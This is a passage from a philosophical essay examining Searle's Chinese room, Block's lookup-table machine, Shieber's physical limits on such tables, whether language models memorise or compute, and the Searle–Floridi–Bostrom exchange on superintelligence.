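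4. The people outside call the first batch "a script", the second "a story" and the third "questions". They call the symbols he hands back "answers" and the rules "the program". He knows none of this.
5. Eventually he gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from those of a native Chinese speaker.
6. The same people also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way.

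Searle's Chinese answers look as good from outside as his English ones, but he understands only the English stories. He has followed the whole program, so following it cannot be enough for understanding. He concludes that a computer running the program understands nothing either, since it has nothing that he lacked.

Searle was more cautious about whether programs might explain human understanding. He admitted that he had not disproved the idea that understanding English also consists of manipulating symbols by rules, only more of them, but he said that nobody had given any reason to believe it.

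### From syntax to semantics

Searle later gave his argument as a short list of premises. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1987), in *Fast Thinking*, quotes the list in order to attack it. In slightly different words, it goes:

1. Programs are purely formal, which is to say that they consist of syntax.
2. Syntax is not the same as semantics, and is not enough by itself to produce it.
3. Minds have contents, which is to say that they have semantics.
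4. So having a program is not the same as having a mind, and is not enough by itself to produce one.

Syntax here means the shapes of symbols and the rules for arranging them, while semantics means what the symbols stand for. If you type "2 plus 2 equals" into a computer, it will print "4", but Searle says the computer has no idea that "4" means four, or anything at all, and that its users supply the meaning.

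The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which the Chinese room is meant to support. The man in the room has all the syntax anyone could give him, and still doesn't know what the symbols mean. Searle also argued that a simulation of understanding doesn't understand, just as a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't leave us drenched. *Philosophical Foundations* answers that a computer simulation of addition *is* addition, and that whether mental processes are more like storms or more like sums depends on one's theory of mental states. The analogy will therefore persuade only people who already agree with Searle.

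### Brains as machines

Searle wrote that the answer to "Could a machine think?" is obviously yes, because "We are precisely such machines," though readers often take him to have argued that machines cannot think. He thought an artificial machine could think too, if its makers gave it a nervous system sufficiently like ours. A different chemistry might also work, but he thought only experiment could settle that, just as only experiment could settle whether something without chlorophyll can carry out photosynthesis.

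Searle even allowed that a digital computer can think, in the sense that brains think and any brain can be described as some digital computer. He denied only that anything could think *solely* because it was running the right program. He held that thinking depends on what the brain physically does, much as making milk depends on what a mammary gland does, and that even a perfect simulation of lactation produces no milk.

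This makes his objection to strong AI one of principle. Dreyfus's tree-climber might hope for a taller tree, but on Searle's argument a longer program or a faster computer would bring strong AI no closer. If he is right, strong AI as he defined it is false, and calling it merely implausible would be too generous. A machine with a mind, which is what Floridi means by true AI, remains possible, but its makers would have to reproduce whatever it is about brains that produces minds. Searle could not say what that is, so his argument gives no indication of how hard it would be. (He relied on the same distinction in a 2014 review about superintelligence.)

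### The systems reply and the robot reply

Searle had tried his example on AI researchers at several universities and labelled their replies by where he had heard them. According to the systems reply, from Berkeley, the man in the room understands no Chinese, but he is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the stores of symbols and a lot of scratch paper, and the whole system does understand.

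Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and symbols, do the calculations in his head, and leave the room to work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese, so Searle concluded that the system wouldn't either.

Some supporters of the reply said that the man would now contain two systems, one that understands English and another that understands Chinese. Searle replied that the two are not remotely alike. The English system knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". He thought the only reason to credit the Chinese system with understanding was that it gave the right answers, and the dispute was about whether right answers are enough.

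Searle was right that his opponents had assumed what they needed to prove, but his own answer wrongly takes it as a general rule that if a man does not understand something, no system inside him can. A system can have a property that its container lacks. A modern laptop can run an exact simulation of a 1980s home computer, and the simulated machine may run out of memory while the laptop still has plenty. A man who had memorised the program might likewise contain something that understood Chinese without understanding any himself. That sounds bizarre, and nobody has shown that it would happen, but Searle's answer doesn't rule it out.

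The robot reply, from Yale, is that Schank's program lacked understanding because it dealt only in words. If engineers put the computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, so that it could see hamburgers and pick them up, then according to the reply it would know what "hamburger" meant. Searle first observed that anyone who makes this reply gives up part of strong AI, by conceding that symbol manipulation isn't enough and that a mind needs the right causal connections with the world. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols now come from the camera, and some that he hands out move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this, because he is still only matching shapes and understands nothing but the rules.

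Here too Searle looks for understanding in the man, but the reply was about the robot. Still, he conceded in discussing a similar case that if a robot behaved just like a person over a wide range of situations, it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to suppose that it had mental states, so long as we knew nothing more about it. He thought we should drop the idea if we learned that a formal program explained everything the robot did. By the standard of reliable use, the robot understands "hamburger" whatever we learn about its program, so Searle must mean something else by understanding.

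Searle gave a similar answer to people who proposed simulating a Chinese speaker's brain, neuron by neuron. In his version, the man opens and closes valves in a system of water pipes instead of shuffling symbols, with one connection for each synapse. The system produces the right answers, but Searle thought it absurd to say that the man and the pipes together understood Chinese. So he thought that even the simulation Dreyfus had considered possible in principle would not produce a mind.

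### Dennett on fast thinking

Dennett defended strong AI, but he suspected that nobody would ever build an electronic machine with a mind like ours. He thought the right program could give an object a mind, provided it ran fast enough to deal with the world in real time, but he was not sure that anything except a brain could run it that fast.

Dennett began with *Flatland*, the Victorian story about intelligent beings in a two-dimensional world. Nerves in a flat brain could not cross without running into each other, but signals could take turns at the crossings, as cars do at traffic lights. A flat brain could therefore do everything an ordinary one does, only more slowly. The delay could be fatal to a creature that has to fend for itself. Dennett wrote that speed is "of the essence" for intelligence. A creature that thinks a hundred times too slowly would be helpless in our world, though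 it would manage well in one that also moved a hundred times more slowly.

Next Dennett imagined two machines running the same program, one about a million times slower than the other and made of beer cans tied with string. They compute the same function, but only the fast one could guide a body through the real world. For this reason, he says, we might call the fast one literally a mind but not the slow one. He did not mean that great speed adds some mysterious ingredient, since slowing down the outside world would have the same effect.

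Dennett's doubts about electronic minds came from estimates of how fast the brain works. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski had put the brain's speed at 10¹⁵ operations a second, a hundred thousand times faster than the best parallel computers of the time. Dennett also speculated that each neuron might use its own molecules to compute, in which case a chip simulating those molecules might never keep up. Another neuroscientist, Rodolfo Llinás, told him this could not work, because signals would spread from the molecules too slowly to be of use. Dennett admitted that the speculation was "inconclusive at best, and very likely forlorn". Still, he said that if he ever saw something moving about with the quick cleverness of C-3PO, the robot in *Star Wars*, he would bet an organic brain was controlling it.

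This is close to Floridi's later position that true AI is possible but implausible, except that Dennett was worried about speed and Floridi about knowledge. Dennett's worry is much less convincing now, because supercomputers reached 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second in 2008 and the fastest are now more than a thousand times faster. Dennett did warn that Sejnowski's figure might be far too low, but the main reason he gave was the speculation about molecules.

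### Running a language model by hand

Dennett's point about speed is also a problem for the Chinese room. Searle says that people outside cannot tell his answers from a native speaker's, but they could if the answers took centuries to arrive. The delay would depend on the program. A patient person could perhaps have followed Schank's program by hand, but its answers would not have passed for a fluent speaker's.

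A better candidate is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, which produces text one word-fragment at a time. A model that does one multiplication and one addition with each of 50 billion stored numbers needs about 10¹¹ arithmetic operations per fragment. Suppose the man in the room does one operation a second and never sleeps or makes a mistake. Each fragment will take him roughly 3,200 years, and a reply of a hundred fragments will take some 320,000 years, about as long as our species has existed.

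One operation a second is a generous estimate, since few people can multiply two long numbers that quickly, and he must also find each number in his files. Searle's answer to the systems reply requires him to memorise the system, which he could not do, because learning 50 billion numbers at one a second would take nearly 1,600 years.

Most of the delay comes from having only one worker. Many of the operations do not depend on each other, so different people could do them at the same time. If a billion clerks could share the work perfectly, they would finish a fragment in 100 seconds. Real clerks would be much slower, because they would have to wait for one another and pass their results along. None of the billion would need to know any Chinese, and Searle could ask the same question about them that he asked about the man.

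If understanding means reliable use, the man's slowness counts against his understanding, because someone who needs thousands of years to produce a word cannot use it in conversation. But if understanding depends on inner organisation, slowness makes no difference, because the man and the computer carry out the same operations on the same numbers. Dennett himself asks whether patients with Parkinson's disease are demented or have normal brains that are running terribly slowly, a question that makes sense only if a very slow mind could still be a mind.

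If understanding means conscious grasp, the calculation supports neither side directly, but it does make the thought experiment less trustworthy. Readers picture a man with a rule book and a few baskets of symbols, not 50 billion numbers and a third of a million years of arithmetic, and feel sure that nothing in the room understands Chinese. There is little reason to treat their intuition about the small room as a guide to the enormous one. Ned Block's lookup-table machine, which only retrieves stored replies, raises a similar problem of size. Searle's second premise might still be true, however. He could say that fast arithmetic is as meaningless as slow arithmetic, and Dennett's remark that speed adds no mysterious ingredient gives him no reason to change his mind.

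Dennett thought the real dispute was about consciousness. Searle had written that a robot could get along perfectly well in the world and yet "might be a total zombie", meaning that it would have no conscious experience. Dennett objected that nobody could then discover from outside which things had minds. He suggested that left-handed people's brains might only imitate the brains that produce real understanding, and that asking left-handers wouldn't help, since they would give the same answers either way.

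He rejected the second premise because he held that the right program, running on a fast enough machine, has the sort of meaning that people give to words and maps by using them, and that there is no other sort. This commits him to saying that a person's own thoughts have no more built-in meaning than a map does. Someone who finds that harder to believe than Searle's premise will not be persuaded by the argument about speed.

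## How large a machine that only looks up answers would be, 1981 to 2014

Dennett thought that the right program, running fast enough, would have a mind. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block (1981) argued that a program could give all the right answers and still not be the right program. He described a machine that could converse for an hour as well as a person, only by looking up each line in a store of conversations written beforehand.

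### A tree of conversations

Block starts with a one-hour version of Turing's imitation game, now called the Turing test. A keyboard has a limited number of keys and a person can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite. Block imagines a large and clever team, with a very large grant, recording every conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible. To keep the replies consistent, the team might write what Block's fictional Aunt Bertha would say.

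In Block's first version, the machine keeps the whole list on tape. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second line. In another version the conversations form a tree, which the team builds as follows:

1. They list every remark with which the judge might open.
2. Under each remark they write one sensible reply.
3. Under each reply they list every remark the judge might make next, and again write one sensible reply to each.
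4. They continue until the hour is full.

The machine then follows the branch that matches what the judge types. In an example from McDermott (2013), *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, the judge types "It's so sunny today" and the machine, answering as Aunt Bertha, replies that the forecast was for rain. If the judge then admits to lying, the machine moves down the tree to the reply stored under that admission. McDermott adds that the tree must store timings, because Aunt Bertha would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, and a judge would get suspicious if both answers came equally fast.

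Block concluded that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun and put it there. Block compared the machine to a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. By "intelligence" he meant the capacity for thought or reason, which is closest to the sense of "understanding" that depends on inner organisation.

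Block argued against the view, expressed in Michael Dummett's remark about the Martian and the robot, that the right behaviour is enough for intelligence whatever mechanism produces it. He agreed that Martians could be intelligent even if their minds worked quite differently from ours. He claimed only that retrieving stored replies is not enough, so whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. He could not say much about what the machine lacked, beyond a certain "richness" in how it processes information, which might have to do with general principles of learning and problem solving. But he didn't need a better definition of intelligence to reject this one, just as one could reject a definition of life that implied paper clips were alive without having a better one.

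In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour shows this, rather than its inner processes. The machine might fail on questions about recent news, for example, since the team finished writing its answers before the conversation began. Block had already answered that a person can be intelligent without knowing the news, and that the team could imitate a Robinson Crusoe who had heard nothing for twenty-five years.

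### Counting the conversations

Twenty-six letters, a space, a full stop, a comma and a question mark make 30 symbols. There are 900 strings of two symbols, 27,000 strings of three, and 30ⁿ strings of *n*. "Would you rather live by the sea or up in the mountains" has 55 characters, and there are about 1.7 × 10⁸¹ strings of that length, more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. A text of 1,000 characters fills less than a page, and there are about 10¹⁴⁷⁷ strings of that length.

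Nearly all of these strings are gibberish, so the team could answer them all with "Sorry?" A fairer count would include only remarks that make sense. Block used the psychologist George Miller's estimate that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words, and supposed, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of them are meaningful. If an hour's conversation has 100 such sentences, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. The tree is smaller than the list, because only the judge's remarks make it branch. But it would still have more branches than there are atoms in the observable universe by the judge's sixth remark, and 10⁷⁵⁰ branches by the fiftieth.

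Block replied that his machine only had to be logically possible. The claim that intelligence *is* the capacity to give sensible replies is about the concept of intelligence, so a single counterexample refutes it, even one that could exist only in a universe much larger than ours.

Block also thought the machine might be compatible with the laws of physics. If matter were infinitely divisible, the tapes might fit into a space the size of a human head. The team could save room by using Basic English, which has 850 words, or by imitating someone who gets bored and rambles. He admitted that these measures would only delay the explosion in size.

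### Levesque's adding room

It is hard to prove much about conversation, because nobody can say exactly which replies are sensible. In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, Hector Levesque (2009) replaced conversation with addition, where every question has one right answer. Levesque imagines a man who cannot add, sitting in a room with a book of instructions. People hand him lists of twenty ten-digit numbers, and by following the book he always hands back the correct total.

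If the book were a table of every possible list with its total, it would need 10²⁰⁰ entries, because each list contains 200 digits. Nobody could make such a book. A book containing the usual school method would need only a few pages, for the hundred sums of two single digits and some instructions about columns and carrying. Any book small enough to exist must combine the same few rules to get the right total for an enormous number of different lists, so it must contain a real method of addition.

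Levesque used this example against Searle's claim that a man could memorise the Chinese room's whole program and still understand nothing. Someone who memorised the short book would have learned to add, even if nobody had told him what the procedure was called. Levesque argued that even this simple behaviour requires the appropriate mental qualities, and conversation is far more complex.

His argument that the book must contain a method is sound. Whether the man understands addition is less clear. He does if the standard is reliable use, but if he doesn't know that the marks stand for quantities, he will never think to use his skill to count sheep.

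The step from addition to conversation is also uncertain, because a judge may accept a vague reply but would not accept a vague total. Block describes Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA, which imitated a psychiatrist in about two hundred lines of code. If you mentioned your father, its reply might be a question about what else came to mind when you thought of him. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. Yet ELIZA had no method for working out what anyone meant. So good conversation from a small program is evidence of such a method only if the judge is hard to fool.

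### How long a table could last

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepted that Block's machine was logically possible, and calculated how long a conversation it could manage if it filled the universe:

1. Storing information at scales below about 10⁻³⁵ metres would take so much energy that the region would collapse into a black hole. So suppose that every cube of that width holds one bit, the answer to a single yes-or-no question. A cubic metre then holds 10¹⁰⁵ bits.
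2. The part of the universe that could affect us has a volume of at most 10⁷⁹ cubic metres, so it could hold 10¹⁸⁴ bits. Shieber generously raises this to 10²⁰⁰.
3. English carries about one bit of information per character. Roughly speaking, each further character doubles the number of plausible texts, so a table covering every conversation of *n* characters needs about 2ⁿ entries.
4. 2ⁿ reaches 10²⁰⁰ when *n* is about 670. That is about 140 words, which people can say in less than a minute.

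The result hardly depends on the storage estimate. Even if the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the table would still cover only about 800 words of conversation, or less than five minutes. At normal speaking speed, each extra second of conversation makes the table about a hundred thousand times larger.

In a later paper, *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) took account of the time signals take to travel. A reply stored in a distant galaxy would take millions of years to arrive, so only storage close enough to answer before the test ends is useful. Shieber calculated a limit of about 37 seconds without this restriction and about 27 seconds with it. The lower figure does not depend on the age or size of the universe. A machine one mile in radius, storing a trillion bits in every cubic centimetre, would last 5.6 seconds, enough for fewer than twenty words.

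Shieber also rejects Block's suggestion about infinitely divisible matter. According to work on quantum gravity, a region's surface area limits how much information the region can hold, however finely its matter can be divided.

Given these figures, the table must lack replies to most long conversations, but a judge might not start one of those. Shieber therefore treats the test as a sample of possible conversations. Suppose a machine can handle no more than half of all possible conversations, and a judge picks conversations at random. The chance that it handles three quarters of 100 conversations is about 1 in 500, and for 1,000 conversations it is about 1 in 10²⁷. So a machine that keeps passing has almost certainly not memorised its replies.

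Real judges say hello and ask about the weather rather than picking conversations at random, so a table of popular conversations would do much better with them than Shieber's figures suggest. He points out that judges can also adapt their questions to what they have already seen, which could expose a machine faster than random sampling would. But this works only if the judge is trying to expose the machine, and someone who just wants to chat may never go beyond the popular conversations in the table.

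Dennett had already suggested, at a conference in 1978, excluding Block's machine by counting a machine as intelligent only if it avoids this kind of explosion. Block answered that this conceded his point, because it adds a condition about how the machine works inside. Shieber agrees that it does, but argues that behaviour can show whether a machine meets the condition, since physics rules out a machine that behaves the same way without meeting it. He does not claim that passing the test proves intelligence, only that Block's argument fails to show that it doesn't.

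Block's argument still works against anyone who defines intelligence as behaviour. Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot pointed out, in a 2009 discussion that McDermott quotes, that Turing did not define it that way. They read him as claiming only that, in the actual world, a machine that does well in the imitation game thinks, and no actual lookup-table machine will ever do well in it.

### Making a table out of a mind

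McDermott doubted that a lookup table, even an imaginary one, would obviously lack intelligence. Suppose cognitive scientists one day write a program that models Aunt Bertha's whole mind, which he thinks nobody can yet rule out. The program's next reply depends on what the judge has typed so far, and the judge can type only a finite number of things in an hour. Another program could therefore work out all of Bertha's replies in advance and store them. Programmers often speed up software in much the same way, by saving results it would otherwise recalculate.

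Nobody has to think up replies to make this table, so one cannot say that it merely repeats its authors' cleverness. McDermott calls it an "optimized" version of the original program. He concludes that anyone who attributes mental states to the original should also attribute them to the table, though its mental life would last only an hour.

Block had said that such a machine would be just as unintelligent if it had arisen by cosmic accident, because it produces its replies by such an elementary process. This seems the better view if understanding depends on inner organisation. Converting the program into a table preserves its replies but can discard everything else about it. A recording of a pianist likewise reproduces every note but cannot play from a new score. McDermott has the stronger view if understanding is reliable use, since the table and the original program give the same replies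 for the whole hour. He claims only that one cannot dismiss the table's intelligence out of hand, not that the table would be intelligent.

### Why growth rates matter

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that a lookup table could pass a Turing test of any fixed length. Any argument that no program could pass such a test, such as one from Gödel's theorem, must therefore be wrong. Sceptics have to argue instead that no program of feasible size could pass in a feasible time. That claim depends on how quickly the required resources grow as conversations get longer, and limits on computability do not support it.

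Aaronson noticed that excluding the lookup table because of its size has an odd consequence. Two programs might give identical replies, one from a table that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation and the other by an efficient method. If only the second had a mind, and its efficiency were the reason, then having a mind would depend on a distinction from computer science. He was reluctant to go that far. Treating size only as evidence avoids this conclusion. A small program that answers well must be doing something other than looking up complete conversations, which may or may not be thinking.

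### Two implausible machines

Block's machine, which would converse perfectly by looking up its answers in a table, is logically possible but practically implausible. Floridi says the same of true AI. This is awkward for anyone who uses Block's machine to argue that perfect conversation might be mindless, and then dismisses strong AI because nobody will ever build it. That reason for dismissing strong AI applies to the table too, and if logical possibility is enough to make the table worth considering, it is enough for strong AI.

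Floridi's own examples avoid this difficulty, because dishwashers and chess programs exist. The reason for calling the lookup machine implausible is also stronger than the reason for calling strong AI implausible. The table for an hour's conversation exceeds the capacity of the universe by hundreds of orders of magnitude, and no engineering discovery will change that, whereas people may yet acquire the knowledge that Floridi says they lack.

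This helps supporters of strong AI less than they might hope, because a compact program can also lack understanding. A pocket calculator computes sums instead of looking them up, yet few people think it understands numbers. Shieber gives a six-line program that can pass two Turing tests at once. It sends each judge's remarks to the other, so both believe they are talking to a person, and in effect they are. The program can be this short because the judges supply all the intelligence, as the two grandmasters do for the man playing them both.

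Block offered harder cases, in which a computer might work out what you would say by calculating the motion of every particle in your body, or by applying a complete theory of your psychology, and then say it. Neither method has to grow exponentially with the length of the conversation, as the table does, because the computer could keep solving the same equations for an hour or a decade. Block thought it arguable that these machines would not be intelligent either, but he told Shieber in 2002 that this went too far. It is hard to see what organisation a complete working model of someone's thinking would lack. The calculator is a more convincing example of method without understanding, though it cannot hold a conversation.

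### Are language models lookup tables?

A language model with a trillion parameters (the stored numbers it calculates with) takes up about two terabytes if each number has 16 bits. By Shieber's estimate, a complete table of that size would cover only about 44 characters, or nine words. Current models give sensible replies to questions hundreds of words long that nobody has asked before, so they cannot be using a complete table.

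In principle, one could replace a language model with a table, as McDermott did with Aunt Bertha. A model that distinguishes 100,000 word-fragments could receive 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different texts of a thousand fragments, and the table would list its reply to each. This is no reason to call the model a lookup table, because one could do the same with anything that has a finite number of possible inputs, probably including a person during an hour's conversation.

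Memorising only some of the answers is feasible. Two terabytes could hold the plain text of about three million books, enough to include well-known riddles and the answers to old exams. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), John Morris and colleagues trained models on random strings, which contain no pattern and so can be reproduced only by memorising them. They estimated that the models could memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter. If that holds for a model with a trillion parameters, it could memorise about 450 gigabytes. Developers train the largest models on tens of terabytes of text, so such a model could hold a great deal of its training text word for word, but not most of it.

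The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner compare language models with Block's machine in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024). They take seriously the worry that a model may do well on a test because its training text included the answers. But they argue that retrieval does not explain everything models do, since models can combine patterns from that text into something new. This seems right, though producing new combinations is a fairly low standard. ELIZA also produced sentences that nobody had written, by inserting people's words into its stock replies.

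Researchers can sometimes look inside a model to see whether it is looking up answers or working them out. Neel Nanda and colleagues did so in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), using a small network that learned to add as if on a clock face with 113 hours. At first the network memorised the sums in its training data and got others wrong. After much more training, it got the others right as well. The researchers found that it had learned to represent numbers as angles and add them by combining rotations. There are only 12,769 such sums, so a table of answers would have been feasible, and the researchers could not have inferred from the network's size that it had found a method.

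Block also described a hybrid that is closer to a language model than his famous machine is. It would imitate an ordinary person rather than a perfect conversationalist, using a fairly small number of stored conversations and tricks like Weizenbaum's. A language model may likewise combine stored text with its own methods, some general and some little better than tricks, and the mixture will vary with the question. It could easily have memorised the answer to a famous riddle, but it must have a method if it correctly adds twenty new ten-digit numbers without a calculator.

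## Searle, Floridi and Dennett on superintelligence, 2014 to 2019

The people who wrote Block's table supplied every clever remark in it. In 1965 the British mathematician Irving John Good, who had worked with Turing at Bletchley Park during the war, imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass any person, including its makers, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

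Good's argument assumes that the machine already exists, and gives no reason to think that anyone will build it. Even if someone did, an explosion might not follow. Suppose the first redesign improves the machine by 10 points on some scale, the next by 5, the next by 2.5, and so on. The total gain would never exceed 20 points, however many redesigns there were. An explosion would happen only if the gains did not shrink too quickly, and nobody knows whether they would.

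Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, revived the idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He expected machines to surpass people soon after reaching human level, but was much less sure when they would reach it. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the safety of advanced AI, sets out his view. In a 2013 survey of the most cited AI researchers, the median estimates were a 10 per cent chance that machines could do most human jobs by 2024, 50 per cent by 2050 and 90 per cent by 2070. Bostrom thought these estimates gave too little probability to later dates. He remarked that since the 1940s people had always expected such machines in about twenty years. He also left open whether a superintelligent machine would be conscious.

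### Searle's review and the letters that followed

Searle thought that consciousness was the whole issue. In October 2014 he reviewed Bostrom's book in The New York Review of Books, together with Floridi's *The 4th Revolution*. He relied on a distinction between things that exist whatever anyone thinks and those that exist only because people treat them in a certain way. The mercury in a thermometer rises on a hot day whether or not anybody is looking, but on Searle's view it carries information about the temperature only because people read it that way. He thought the same was true of whatever is in a computer. According to the summary in COVE's *John R. Searle, “What Your Computer Can’t Know” (2014)*, he held that a computer cannot really compute anything by itself, since its output means nothing until somebody interprets it.

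By 2014 Searle was saying that even the computing depends on people. This goes further than the Chinese room argument, which accepted that the man in the room was following a program and asked only whether doing so made him understand Chinese. Searle concluded that superintelligent computers would have, "literally speaking, no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". As MIRI quotes him, he did not think they posed a real danger of rising up by themselves, because without consciousness their malice could not be real. Bostrom's argument, however, did not depend on malice.

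The distinction doesn't support such a flat conclusion. Perhaps nothing counts as a computer until somebody treats it as one, but the switches inside it, like neurons, operate regardless of what anyone thinks. Searle had always said that brains produce minds through what they physically do, and that only experiment could show which other materials might do the same. So he could say that calling a machine a computer does not give it a mind, but he could not say that the physical events inside it produce no mind, since he did not know which features of brains produce minds.

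Floridi answered with a letter calling the review "astonishingly shallow and misguided". Much of the exchange concerned whether reality consists of information. Floridi denied having said that it does, and argued that information depends on both a message and someone to receive it. He compared information to food. What counts as food depends partly on the animal eating it, but sand is never food. Searle replied that all information depends on conscious minds. He added that it was false to call the world informational and trivial to say that our concepts of the world are.

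The two men hardly differed on machines. Floridi agreed that digital systems do not think or know anything, and wrote that whether they could was not the pressing question, "for they cannot". He was more concerned with what these systems could do now that people had filled the world around them with sensors, data and devices, which let a machine succeed without understanding anything. He later gave the example of industrial robots, which build cars only because engineers first build a factory around them.

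The words "for they cannot" could describe either the systems of 2014 or digital systems in general. The first reading fits well with Floridi's view that true AI is possible but implausible. On the second, he was agreeing with Searle that no digital system could ever think, which would make true AI on a digital computer impossible. In his 2015 essay, Floridi tried to stand apart from both sides. He called people who expect superintelligence Singularitarians, and those who think that computers can never think AItheists, a pun on "atheists". He put Searle among the AItheists, although he said he agreed with much of what Searle believed. He complained that AItheists go on to treat computers as electric typewriters that raise no new philosophical problems.

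### Floridi's argument

Floridi developed his case in that essay and in two pieces from the following year, a *Financial Times* article called *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines* (2016) and *Should we be afraid of AI?*, which he wrote for the magazine *Aeon*. He added to it in 2022. The whole argument goes roughly like this:

1. As far as anyone knows, there is no contradiction in supposing that somebody builds true AI.
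2. But there is no contradiction in supposing countless other things that nobody should expect or prepare for. So freedom from contradiction is no reason to take true AI seriously.
3. Nobody knows how to begin building a mind, partly because people understand so little about their own brains and intelligence.
4. Improving today's computers does not bring a mind any closer. Existing smart machines are like Dreyfus's climber, who has reached the top of the tree and is no nearer the Moon.
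5. No computer, not even a quantum computer, can compute anything that a Turing machine can't, and nobody can explain how a conscious mind would arise from a Turing machine.
6. So true AI is utterly implausible, and nobody should lose sleep over it.

### Legacies, teapots and vampires

Floridi had compared true AI to a legacy from an unknown relative, and he later added Bertrand Russell's teapot as another analogy. Russell imagined someone claiming that a china teapot orbits the Sun between the Earth and Mars, too small for any telescope to detect. It would be absurd to demand that people believe this just because nobody could disprove it.

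These examples show that an absence of contradiction proves very little. But people have other reasons for dismissing the legacy and the teapot. They know that rich strangers rarely turn out to be relatives, and that a teapot could be in orbit only if somebody had put it there, which nobody has had reason to do. If several wealthy companies had spent decades trying to launch teapots towards Mars, Russell's claim would sound much less silly. So the comparison works only if there are independent reasons for thinking true AI about as unlikely as the teapot, and Floridi has to provide them in the rest of his argument.

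Floridi also answers people who would take precautions against true AI just in case. By that reasoning, he says, everyone should carry a wooden stake in case they meet a vampire. But people sensibly insure their houses against fires that will probably never happen, and Floridi has not shown that true AI is as unlikely as a vampire rather than only as unlikely as a house fire.

Floridi calls strong AI implausible, but he also approves of Turing's remark that the question "Can machines think?" is "too meaningless to deserve discussion". A claim has to mean something before it can be implausible. Perhaps Floridi means only that people argue about thinking without saying what would count as an example. His own examples, such as HAL and the robots in *Star Wars*, give a rough idea of what he thinks will never exist, but they do not settle whether these machines would need to be conscious or only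 to behave as they do in the films.

### Not knowing how to build a mind

Not knowing how to do something is a poor reason to think nobody ever will. MIRI gives the example of a well-informed person in 1850 thinking about aircraft. Every attempt to build one had failed, so this person had good reason to doubt that anyone would succeed within sixty years. But without a sound theory of flight, they had no basis for declaring that success was centuries away.

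Floridi recalls a colleague who argued that since people had once wrongly thought flight impossible, they should take the prospect of superintelligence seriously. He objected that one could argue the same way for anything, including becoming immortal. That is a fair reply to his colleague, but MIRI used the flight example more modestly. It allowed that people today might be in the position of someone in 1750 rather than 1850, and concluded only that nobody should be confident either way. The Next Web (2016) was less careful in its reply to Floridi's newspaper article. It rightly pointed out that something that hasn't happened yet may still happen, but then cited Moore's law as if faster chips were bound to produce a self-conscious machine, which Floridi had just denied.

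People can also make things they do not understand. Brewers made beer for thousands of years before anyone knew what yeast was. Evolution is a more important example because it produced minds without understanding anything, which shows that making a mind does not require understanding one. Engineers can similarly set a goal and let a program find its own way to reach it, without knowing in advance what the program will find.

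But evolution was extremely slow and wasteful. In a 2019 debate, David Chalmers cited an estimate that about 10²⁹ animals have lived on Earth, most of them worms. If making a mind by trial and error took anywhere near that many trials, engineers would have great difficulty succeeding, though they have some advantages over evolution. Dennett pointed out in 1994 that robot builders can copy what one robot has learned directly into the next, whereas an animal's genes do not pass on what it has learned. Nobody knows how much time this would save. The ignorance Floridi cites is real, but it includes not knowing how hard the task is, so it is difficult to use as evidence that the task is hopeless.

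### Moore's law and the giant turkey

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil extrapolated from such trends to predict that AI would escape human comprehension and control by 2045. Floridi answers with a joke from *The Economist*. The average turkey weighed 13.2 pounds in 1929 and over 30 pounds by 2014. If this growth continued, turkeys would be as big as people in 150 years and bigger than the Earth within 6,000. In practice, such growth tends to slow and stop.

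This is a good objection to Kurzweil. It is less effective against Bostrom, who did not rely on Moore's law and was unsure when human-level AI would come. We can also know that growth will eventually stop without knowing where it will stop. Chess programs cannot keep improving forever, because there is a limit to how well anyone can play, but they were still far from that limit when they passed the best human players.

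Floridi adds that chips measure computing power, not intelligence. His robot vacuum cleaner, he writes in the *Financial Times*, may clean better every year but "will never book a holiday for itself with my credit card". That example covers only one kind of machine, but he also cites the Loebner Prize, an annual competition based on the Turing test, as evidence that AI research as a whole was stuck. He had bet that no program would win its gold medal by July 2018. In 2015 a judge typed that a car could not fit in a parking space because it was too small, and asked what was too small. The program that won that year's consolation prize replied, "I'm not a walking encyclopaedia, you know." Floridi concludes that programs were still using tricks from the 1960s.

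Language models now answer questions like this easily, so the example no longer shows that research is stuck. It was always weak evidence, because the programs in that competition were not the best researchers could produce. Floridi can still say that a machine might answer correctly without having a mind. But his comparison with the tree would then be about strong AI, and he could no longer support it by pointing to machines that perform badly.

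### Limits on what computers can compute

Floridi is right that quantum computers do not escape the limits Turing discovered. A Turing machine can simulate a quantum computer, although it may take vastly longer. A quantum computer may therefore make some intractable problems practical, but it cannot solve uncomputable ones.

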